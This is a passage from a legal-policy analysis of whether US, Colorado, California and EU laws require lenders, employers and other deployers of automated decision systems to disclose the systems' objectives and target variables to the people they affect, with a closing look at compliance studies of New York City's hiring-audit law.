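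In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B but left its notice requirements unchanged. The amendment removed liability for disparate impact, which had let applicants challenge a practice that harmed a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

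The change still makes a statement of objectives less useful to a borrower. Suppose she learned that her lender predicts profit, and could show that predicting profit excludes many more women than predicting late payment would. Before the change, she might have had a disparate-impact claim under Regulation B. Now she would have to prove intentional discrimination or find a claim under another law.

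### Colorado's statute and its draft rules

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions that would have required deployers to tell people a system's purpose before using it on them. The law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the replacement leaves out the earlier law's detailed consumer disclosures and impact assessments.

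The new statute applies from 1 January 2027 to automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version that the Senate adopted on second reading, sets out two notices. Before using a system, a deployer must give notice that it does so, and a prominent public posting or link is enough. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must send her:

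- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it;
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to correct the data and to ask for human review.

None of these items is an objective. Developers must give deployers a general statement of the system's intended uses, but deployers do not have to pass it on to the people they make decisions about. Even if they did, a renter could not tell from an intended use such as "tenant screening" what the system predicts.

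The legislature left the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft filed in August 2026, would again require deployers to disclose purpose. A notice after an adverse decision would have to describe "the specific purpose for which the Deployer used" the system. The draft does not define that phrase, and its examples describe how the deployer used the system but not what the deployer wanted. In one, an employer used a system to produce a score that counted equally with its interviewers' scores, and in another, a landlord used a system to produce a score for setting security deposits. By that standard, a lender could meet the requirement by writing only "to score loan applications".

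The draft's rules on scores and inferences come closer to requiring disclosure of objectives. If a score was a principal reason for the decision, the notice must give the score and identify the data behind it. If an inference was a principal reason, the notice must explain it. In the department's example, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 "predicting future likelihood of property damage". A notice in those words would tell the tenant the target variable. Some of the department's sample notices also name a target variable, such as a borrower's likelihood of repaying a debt or a pupil's future academic performance, but none of the samples gives the deployer's goal.

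The usefulness of naming the target is clearest in a sample about home insurance. An insurer denies a claim because of the claimant's earlier claims and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims". Whether she will claim again has no bearing on whether this claim is valid. She can raise that objection because the notice named the prediction. (The department cautions that its samples do not imply that the practices in them are lawful.)

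The draft also covers some decision rules, because a notice must disclose any factor that led to automatic denial. One sample notice states that the applicant's income was above the $75,000 limit for a programme that helps with house-buying costs. A notice is less certain to include a model's cut-off, because the rule refers to personal data that caused a denial, not to thresholds in general.

### Who would miss out in Colorado

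The woman who was refused a $10,000 loan would gain little from the "specific purpose" requirement. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the federal credit notice on time can leave out the specific purpose and has to add only the information about the system and its data, and the explanation of her rights. The Senate's version of the bill was stricter for lenders, accepting a federal notice only if it also met the state's requirements.

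Landlords and employers could do the same by sending a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which need not give reasons. A renter rejected because of a screening company's report might therefore learn less than one rejected by the landlord's own system. The Senate's version also exempted many insurers that another Colorado law covers, and most decisions by health insurers and hospitals subject to federal health-privacy law. So a patient whose insurer refused to pay for treatment would usually get no statement of purpose under these rules either.

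Where the requirement does apply, the deployer may know only enough to describe its own use of the system. The August draft addresses companies that build a product on somebody else's language model, such as the maker of the hiring tool that ranked applicants for the supervisor's job. Such a company must obtain the original developer's documentation as far as possible and pass it on to its customers. The documentation should include, where appropriate, instructions for working out the main factors behind an output, but the draft does not require it to include a target variable or a training objective.

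### From the draft to enforcement

The department used its rulemaking page, Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, to invite comments on the August draft and promise a revised version, which came out on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, gives the US Chamber of Commerce's view of the interim draft, which required deployers to name their data sources and give people their scores on request. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, and warned that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged the department to strengthen the rules.

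Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises another comment, which came closer to the question of objectives. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked the department to separate the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Thornhill imagines an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer wanted twelve. If a notice says only that the employer considered "employment information", she does not know what to check. If she knows the criterion, she can question the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or what it inferred from her short experience. Disclosing the deployer goal would also let her question why the employer wanted twelve months.

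The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, although Staney reported in early December that they were not yet final (*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, 2026). The rules cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Since the department revised and renumbered parts of them after August, a deployer should check that the adopted text still contains the "specific purpose" requirement before designing a notice around it.

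Anyone who breaks the rules may face no penalty for a while. Only the attorney general can enforce the statute, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix the violation. A refused borrower, by contrast, can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. When the department published its interim draft, it also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind future decisions.

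xAI challenged the 2024 law on constitutional grounds. It and the attorney general then jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026, according to National Law Review. The replacement statute later removed much of what xAI had objected to. Although the order predates the new statute, Staney treats it as still in force and reports that it will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The duties begin on 1 January regardless, and a deployer that waits for the ruling may have only those two weeks to prepare.

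### California's rules on purpose and logic

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy act, apply from the same day and set firmer requirements for disclosing purpose. Section 7220 requires a pre-use notice that explains in plain language the specific purpose for which the business plans to use the system, and forbids generic descriptions. The notice must also explain what kind of output the system produces and how the business will use it.

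A person can request more information under section 7222. The business must then tell her the specific purpose for which it used the system on her, how it used the output in the decision, and enough about the system's logic for her to understand how it turned her data into that output. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes this information as including the parameters and the output itself.

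These provisions probably go further than Colorado's draft, but they do not specify which layer of the objective a business must disclose. A landlord could describe its system's purpose as "setting security deposits" or as "predicting whether tenants will damage the flat". The second description is more specific and more useful. It would also be hard to explain how a system produced a score of 82 without saying what the score measures. But neither section expressly requires the business to name the predicted outcome. A drafter who wants the target variable in the notice should require "the outcome that the system predicts" rather than rely on the word "purpose".

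California's notice comes early enough for a renter to look elsewhere, or to opt out of the automated decision where the regulations allow it. In Colorado, all she would learn before the decision is that the landlord uses such a system.

California's rules apply to fewer deployers. The privacy act covers only businesses that meet at least one of three tests: annual revenue of roughly $28 million, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such data. The system must also replace or nearly replace human decision-making. For the employer that used a language model to rank 300 applicants, California's rules don't cover the ranking if the recruiter knows how to interpret it, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Staney explains that Colorado's adopted rules presume the ranking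 influenced the decision once the recruiter has seen it. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter reviewed the applicants independently.

The refused borrower is again unlikely to benefit. California's rules cover lending decisions, but the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy. That law covers most of what a lender collects from someone who applies for a personal loan. California's list of covered decisions does not include insurance.

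### The Eightfold lawsuit

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers sort candidates. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, partly from sources the applicants don't know about, and scores each of them from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in the job. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency and its evaluations consumer reports under both the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Eightfold denies gathering data in this way and says it uses the data that candidates and employers provide.

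If the applicants are right, an employer would have to tell each candidate in a separate document that it planned to obtain a report on her, and get her written permission. It would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of the report, and send her a notice afterwards. She could dispute anything inaccurate in the report.

The case depends largely on what Eightfold does for its customers. The Act defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others. The applicants think this describes a company that compiles profiles and sells scores. A software supplier can answer that the employer is evaluating its own candidates and merely using the supplier's tool. That answer is more convincing if the tool uses only the candidates' own applications than if the supplier adds information of its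 own. Circular 2024-06 would have helped the applicants, but after its withdrawal they have to rely on the statute itself.

Even a complete victory would reveal little about the system's objectives. A candidate might see her score and the data behind it, and she could correct a wrong job title. But the phrase "likely to succeed" does not identify the target variable unless someone explains how the developer measured success. The model might have learned from who got an interview, who was promoted or who stayed for two years, and the Act does not require anyone to tell a rejected candidate which it was. The Act's general right to see one's file even excludes "risk scores or predictors".

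If hiring scores count as consumer reports, some Colorado applicants could receive less information, because the August draft would let an employer send the federal notice and omit the specific purpose and the principal reasons. A legislature that extends credit-report law to AI scores should therefore first add those details to the federal notice, or at least not let that notice replace a fuller one.

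### Which objectives each rule reaches

The Colorado row in this table follows the August 2026 draft.

| Rule | Deployer goal | Target variable | Training objective | Decision rule | Instructions to a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | No | No | No | Only a fact that caused automatic refusal | Only a factor that counted against the applicant |
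| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | No, even when the notice gives a credit score | No | No | No |
| Colorado, where no federal notice replaces the state one | Perhaps, as the "specific purpose" | Usually, if a score or inference was a principal reason | No | Automatic-denial factors, and the system's role beside human reviewers | Perhaps, as principal reasons |
| California | Perhaps, as the "specific purpose" | Probably, though neither section names it | No | How the business used the output, but not clearly the cut-off | Perhaps, as part of the logic |

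## Using the GDPR and the EU AI Act

European law comes closer than American credit law to requiring a statement of objectives. The GDPR's duties to disclose purposes and the "logic involved" may already cover some objectives. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to record what certain systems are "designed to optimise for", although the record is for regulators. A refused applicant in Europe can therefore reasonably argue that the law entitles them to know the system's objective, but the EU's highest court has not yet ruled on that argument.

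### What the GDPR requires organisations to tell people

The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. This is usually the deployer, and sometimes the developer as well. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. She can also ask for information later under Article 15, and the controller normally has a month to answer.

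All three articles give her the right to know the purposes of the processing, whether or not a computer makes the decision. If the controller's legal ground for using her data is its own "legitimate interests", Articles 13 and 14 also require it to name those interests.

When the GDPR requires a controller to explain the logic behind an automated decision, the controller must also tell the person that the decision-making is automated and describe "the significance and the envisaged consequences" for them. That phrase covers what may happen to the person, not what the controller hopes to gain. In guidelines that EU privacy regulators revised in 2018, a car insurer meets the requirement by warning drivers that dangerous driving may raise their premiums. A driver who reads the warning still does not know whether the insurer's model predicts her risk of an accident or her likelihood of switching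 to a competitor.

### Which decisions count as automated

The duty to explain the logic depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, so the woman refused a loan would qualify if she had applied in Europe. An applicant for the warehouse job probably would not, if the recruiter really considered the language model's ranking instead of just approving it. Articles 13 to 15 require information about the logic "at least in those cases", which encourages controllers to explain other decisions but probably doesn't require them to.

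The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 broadened what counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had scored a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender might not have been able to explain it.

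This helps with disclosing objectives, because the bureau knows what its score predicts, but only where the scoring company is a controller. A developer that sells software for a lender to run may have no duty to the lender's customers. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that *SCHUFA* also left open how much a controller has to explain.

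For consumer loans, a newer law largely avoids the Article 22 problem. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit has required national laws to entitle borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee makes the decision. The explanation must cover the "logic and risks involved", which raises the same question of what "logic" includes.

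### Whether "purpose" includes the objective

A purpose is the GDPR's nearest equivalent to a deployer goal. Article 5 requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". In a 2013 opinion on the same requirement in an earlier law, regulators warned that phrases such as "marketing purposes" are usually too vague. A loan applicant could argue that predicting default and predicting profit are different purposes. She might willingly share six months of bank transactions to show that she can repay, but object to the lender using them to estimate how much interest it could earn from her.

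The lender would reply that both predictions serve the same purpose, deciding whether to lend, and that the GDPR requires it to disclose what the data are for, not how a model works. The regulators' 2018 guidelines support the lender. In their example of a good explanation, a lender tells a refused applicant that scoring helps it "make fair and responsible lending decisions" and lists the kinds of data it used. Any lender could use that sentence, whatever its model predicted. Under the current guidance, then, "purpose" probably covers a broadly worded deployer goal but not the target variable.

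The duty to name legitimate interests is more promising, because an interest is something the controller wants for itself. *Mousse*, a January 2025 case, concerned a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The Court held that a company cannot rely on an interest it did not disclose when it collected the data. So a lender that scores applicants for profit but mentions only "preventing defaults" risks losing its legal ground for the scoring.

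A lender can avoid the duty to disclose its legitimate interests by choosing another legal ground, such as its legal obligation to check whether borrowers can afford a loan. Since Article 15 doesn't mention legitimate interests, an applicant who threw away the original notice cannot use an access request to ask what those interests were.

Training a model also has a purpose, which would be hard to describe specifically without mentioning what the model learns to predict. But the people entitled to that information are the 200,000 past borrowers whose records the developer used, not the new applicant.

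### The dispute over "logic involved"

Scholars began arguing about what the GDPR means by "the logic involved" before the regulation applied. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR guarantees only explanations of how a system generally works, not explanations of particular decisions. A right to an explanation "of the decision reached" appears only in the non-binding preamble. A notice under Article 13 arrives before any decision, so it can describe only the system, and Article 15 uses the same words as Article 13.

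Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated, since anyone who fully understood a system could work out what it would do with a given person's data. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, Margot Kaminski (2019) read the GDPR's articles together with its preamble and the regulators' guidelines, and concluded that individuals must get enough information to contest a decision, while regulators and auditors should see much more.

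The disagreement matters less for disclosing a system's objectives than for explaining individual decisions. A target variable is general information about the system, because it is the same for every applicant. Even Wachter and colleagues accept that controllers must explain a system's general functionality, and they give its "requirements specification" as an example. On Selbst and Powles's reading, controllers must disclose the target variable if it helps someone contest the decision. It would help, for example, if a landlord used a score trained on loan repayments. On either reading, however, a controller could describe its data and their weights in detail and claim to have explained the logic without mentioning the target.

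### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on "the logic involved" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind her score. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score.

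CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had done what was required, although the company had disclosed nothing new since the ruling. She appealed to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
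- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value she received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check that these were true, the expert also wanted a list of scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. There was good reason for suspicion, because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK indicated very good credit, yet the assessment it gave the phone company had led that company to refuse her. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires and what happens when the controller claims that the information is secret.

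### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce a result such as a credit profile, and that this covers "all relevant information" about them. This right is mainly meant to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result, which largely settled the scholars' dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

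An explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the standard by itself, and a controller can't use its system's complexity as an excuse.

A small example shows what a formula leaves out. Suppose a lender calculates

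*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3.6 − 0.7*a* − 0.2*b*))

where *a* is 1 if the applicant has been in her job for less than a year and 0 otherwise, and *b* is her card balances in thousands of euros. With a new job and balances of €4,000, she gets *p* = 0.11, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.08. Most applicants could not use this formula. The Court's alternative is much clearer: "If your card balances had been €2,200, we would have approved you." (That would have brought *p* just below 0.08.)

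But neither version reveals which outcome has probability *p*. It could be late payment or early repayment. In the case itself, the expert's list of four items also omitted the outcome that the score predicts, and the judgment describes the score only as a forecast of CK's "future behaviour".

### Applying the judgment to a statement of objectives

The judgment in CK's case supports a strong argument that the logic includes the target variable, although the case didn't raise the question of objectives. An applicant can hardly understand the principles behind a score without knowing what it estimates, and she can't contest the choice of target if nobody tells her about it. The Court read "logic" as capable of covering "a wide range of 'logics'", and it quoted the regulators' advice that controllers should find simple ways to explain the rationale behind a decision.

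However, that advice is to explain the rationale "or the criteria relied on", which seems to give the controller a choice. The Court's suggestion about different data also supports that reading. If a sentence about card balances can be enough, a lender can argue that it has no duty to add anything about the target. But the Court left the Vienna court to judge what would suffice for CK, so its suggestion is not a general rule that such a sentence is always enough.

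The argument for disclosure seems stronger, at least when the objective is not what an applicant would expect. If a lender seeking more profitable customers cited an applicant's card balances, she might think it doubted she could repay, and would then contest the wrong thing. For an ordinary model that predicts default, a court could reasonably find that the objective was obvious.

There is a good argument that the decision rule is also part of "the procedure", because the lender accepts or rejects each application by applying its cut-off. In CK's case, though, the phone company probably chose the cut-off. Dun & Bradstreet could have told her what the score predicted, but she might have had to ask the phone company what score it required. The deployer goal fits less well, because wanting to lose less money on small contracts explains why a company uses a score, but not how the system processes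 anyone's data. A controller that sent only the mathematical training objective would fail to comply for the same reason as one that sent only a formula.

The word "actually" is useful for all these layers. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between its real profile of CK and the result it had given her. By the same reasoning, a lender that switched from a model of default to a model of profit, but still described the old one, would not have explained the logic it actually applied.

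### When the controller claims a secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". The Court took this approach from a procedure for evidence in civil cases, as *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) had advised.

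The ruling works well for objectives because they are easy to separate from the rest of a model. If a lender claimed that its whole scoring system was secret, an authority could let it withhold the weights but order it to tell a rejected applicant that the score predicts whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years. The EU directive on trade secrets protects information only if it is not generally known among specialists, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A standard measure of default would fail the first test. An unusual target or an exact cut-off might pass, and the authority would then have to weigh the lender's interest in secrecy against the applicant's need to contest the refusal.

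This procedure is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law and the Court's explanation of what the company should have disclosed. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. If a law explicitly required that every applicant be told the target variable, applicants would not have to argue for it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

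In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two sets of amendments to EU digital laws, known together as the Digital Omnibus. One set would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. It now gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The proposal would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions.

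The change would probably affect when companies may automate decisions more than what they must disclose. The right to an explanation would still apply to decisions made solely by automated means. A proposed limit on access requests might have a greater effect on the disclosure of objectives. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* describes new grounds for controllers to charge for such requests or refuse them. The proposal would let a controller treat a request as abusive if the person made it for reasons other than protecting her data. A lender might use this against an applicant who asked for its target variable in order to sue for discrimination, even though the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision.

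The member states were less enthusiastic. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and in March EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the GDPR and AI amendments had "diverged sharply", and only the AI amendments had reached a provisional agreement. Unless the EU adopts the GDPR amendments, anyone drafting a notice should follow Article 22 as it stands.

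### What the AI Act makes developers record

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in its Annex III. The list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide eligibility for public benefits, or set prices for life and health insurance. It does not specifically cover private landlords' screening tools or private insurers' decisions on medical claims, so these rules may not protect a refused renter or patient at all.

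The developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must compile technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to describe the system's intended purpose, its general logic, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and its key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions.

Under these rules, the developer of the American hospital software would have had to record the software's cost target and the assumption behind it. A regulator could then have questioned the assumption without having to discover it first.

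The wording is still loose enough for a developer to write that its system optimises "predictive accuracy", which describes a training objective but not the target variable. The file also doesn't have to contain the lender's profit goal or cut-off, because the developer may not know either.

National authorities and the independent bodies that certify some products can read the file, but few others can. Developers assess most non-biometric systems in Annex III themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the sentence about optimisation before the system goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to design. If the form leaves out the optimisation item, many files may contain nothing useful about objectives. The regulation also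 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documentation through the market regulator when they need it for their work. An equality commission investigating a hiring tool could therefore read the tool's objective, even though the rejected applicants could not.

### What the AI Act tells affected people

The Commission's original proposal for the Act gave individuals no rights (AlgoSoc, *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation*, 2024). The final text has two relevant provisions, a duty to notify people and a right to an explanation.

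The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The Act's preamble adds that deployers should also state the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the developer intends for the system, so "evaluating loan applications" would be enough to state it.

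The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the AI Act's right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated. According to the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, the right should apply when a decision is "based mainly upon" the system's output. This could help the applicant for the supervisor's job, whom the GDPR probably would not help. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

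| Provision | Who receives the information | When | What it reveals about objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, logic involved | Affected person | When the controller obtains her data, and on request | Probably the target variable; arguably the decision rule |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Regulators | Ready before the system goes on the market | What the system optimises for, and why |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Affected person | No time specified | At most, the intended use |
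| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person who asks | After the decision | Perhaps the target variable, as part of the system's "role" |

The entry for Article 86 is the least certain. An employer could describe the system's role by writing, "The system ranked the applications, and our recruiter interviewed the top twenty." That explains how the ranking was used in the procedure, but not what the employer told the model to prefer. A better reading would treat the preference for steady employment as one of the "main elements" of the decision, since it determined who reached the top twenty.

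A deployer that fails to notify people under Article 26 of the AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's list of violations that carry this fine doesn't include Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends mainly on national law. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law article with the same title as Vredenburgh's, identifies enforceability as one of Article 86's structural weaknesses.

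### When the duties begin

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers the duties to prepare technical documentation and to notify people. The legislature blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

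It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply, because the amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, it has applied since August 2026, the date the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) gave Austrian consumers before the amendments. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

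A rule on older systems makes an early start even less likely. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the new rules begin, as every system in use today is, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, and the developer could keep selling the same model to other banks. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

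Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Replacing late payment with profit as the target variable surely should count, because it changes the system's purpose, but retraining the same model on newer loans may not. So for the next few years, most refused borrowers in Europe will have to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

### Passing the Annex IV sentence on

It would take three amendments to get the developer's sentence about optimisation to an affected person. The Act already requires developers to give deployers instructions covering the intended purpose and how to interpret the output, so the legislature could add the target variable to those instructions. It could then require deployers to pass this information on, both when they notify people under Article 26 and when they explain a decision under Article 86. Finally, the deployer would have to add its own goal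 and decision rule, which the developer's file does not contain. A new sentence in both articles might read:

> The deployer shall state in plain language what outcome the system predicts or optimises for, as the provider recorded it under Annex IV; what the deployer uses the output to achieve; and any threshold that determined the decision.

This would take developers little extra work, because they must write the first part anyway. It might also improve the files, since a developer that knew applicants would read its sentence would find it hard to write only "predictive accuracy". But some developers might instead make the sentence vaguer for regulators too. To prevent that, Annex IV should ask for "the outcome that the system predicts, and how the provider measured it".

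An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk use. It would then have to write the Annex IV file, where it would naturally give its instruction to prefer steady employment as what the system optimises for. Under the 2026 amendments, the chatbot's original developer must help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models must separately record what the model itself is designed to optimise for, but that record is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and it would not include the employer's criteria.

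### Telling platform workers the aim

Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers "the aim of the monitoring" and how their automated systems carry it out. The directive covers delivery riders, drivers and others who get work through an app, including the self-employed. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Workers must receive concise information no later than their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Their representatives receive a fuller account, and applicants get information about the systems used in recruitment before the process begins.

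"Aim" is closer to a deployer goal than "logic involved" is. Suppose a platform's app tracks where riders wait between jobs to predict who will accept low pay. The platform would not disclose that aim by writing that it collects location data "to provide the service". A rider who knew the aim could raise it with her union or wait somewhere else.

For systems that make or support decisions, the directive requires platforms to disclose the kinds of decisions, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for measures such as suspending an account, but not the system's aim. A rider might learn why the app tracks her location but not what the job-allocation system is designed to achieve. The directive lets national legislatures adopt rules more favourable to platform workers, so they could require platforms to state the aim of these systems too. Until a country passes a law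 implementing the directive, a rider there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform.

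## Whether required notices are sent and are accurate

Organisations may fail to send the notices a disclosure law requires, or may send inaccurate ones. No law that plainly requires organisations to disclose a target variable has been in force long enough for researchers to study it. Researchers have studied several related duties, with mostly discouraging results.

### New York City's hiring law

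The best-studied example is New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. It must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell applicants that it will use the tool and which job qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

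That last item is the closest the law comes to requiring a statement of objectives. An employer could satisfy it by naming "reliability", without explaining how the developer measured reliability or what the score predicts.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for notices and audits from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit (about 5 per cent) and 12 had posted a notice (about 4 per cent).

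The true figures may be somewhat higher. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, who mostly take professional jobs. A warehouse or a supermarket chain might behave differently.

A larger problem is that when an employer publishes nothing, nobody outside it can tell why. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rank applicants with the same language model. One gives the ranking 60 per cent of the weight and the recruiter's reading of the CV 40 per cent, and the other does the reverse. Only the first has to publish anything, and the second doesn't have to explain why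 it is exempt.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a researcher can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. When the magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply, so the law changed its conduct without getting it to disclose anything.

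### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit that employers, suppliers and auditors had published under the law up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law does not cover all such software.

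The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A rejected applicant who looked a year later could no longer see the version that applied to her. A statement of objectives would have the same weakness if a lender could overwrite it.

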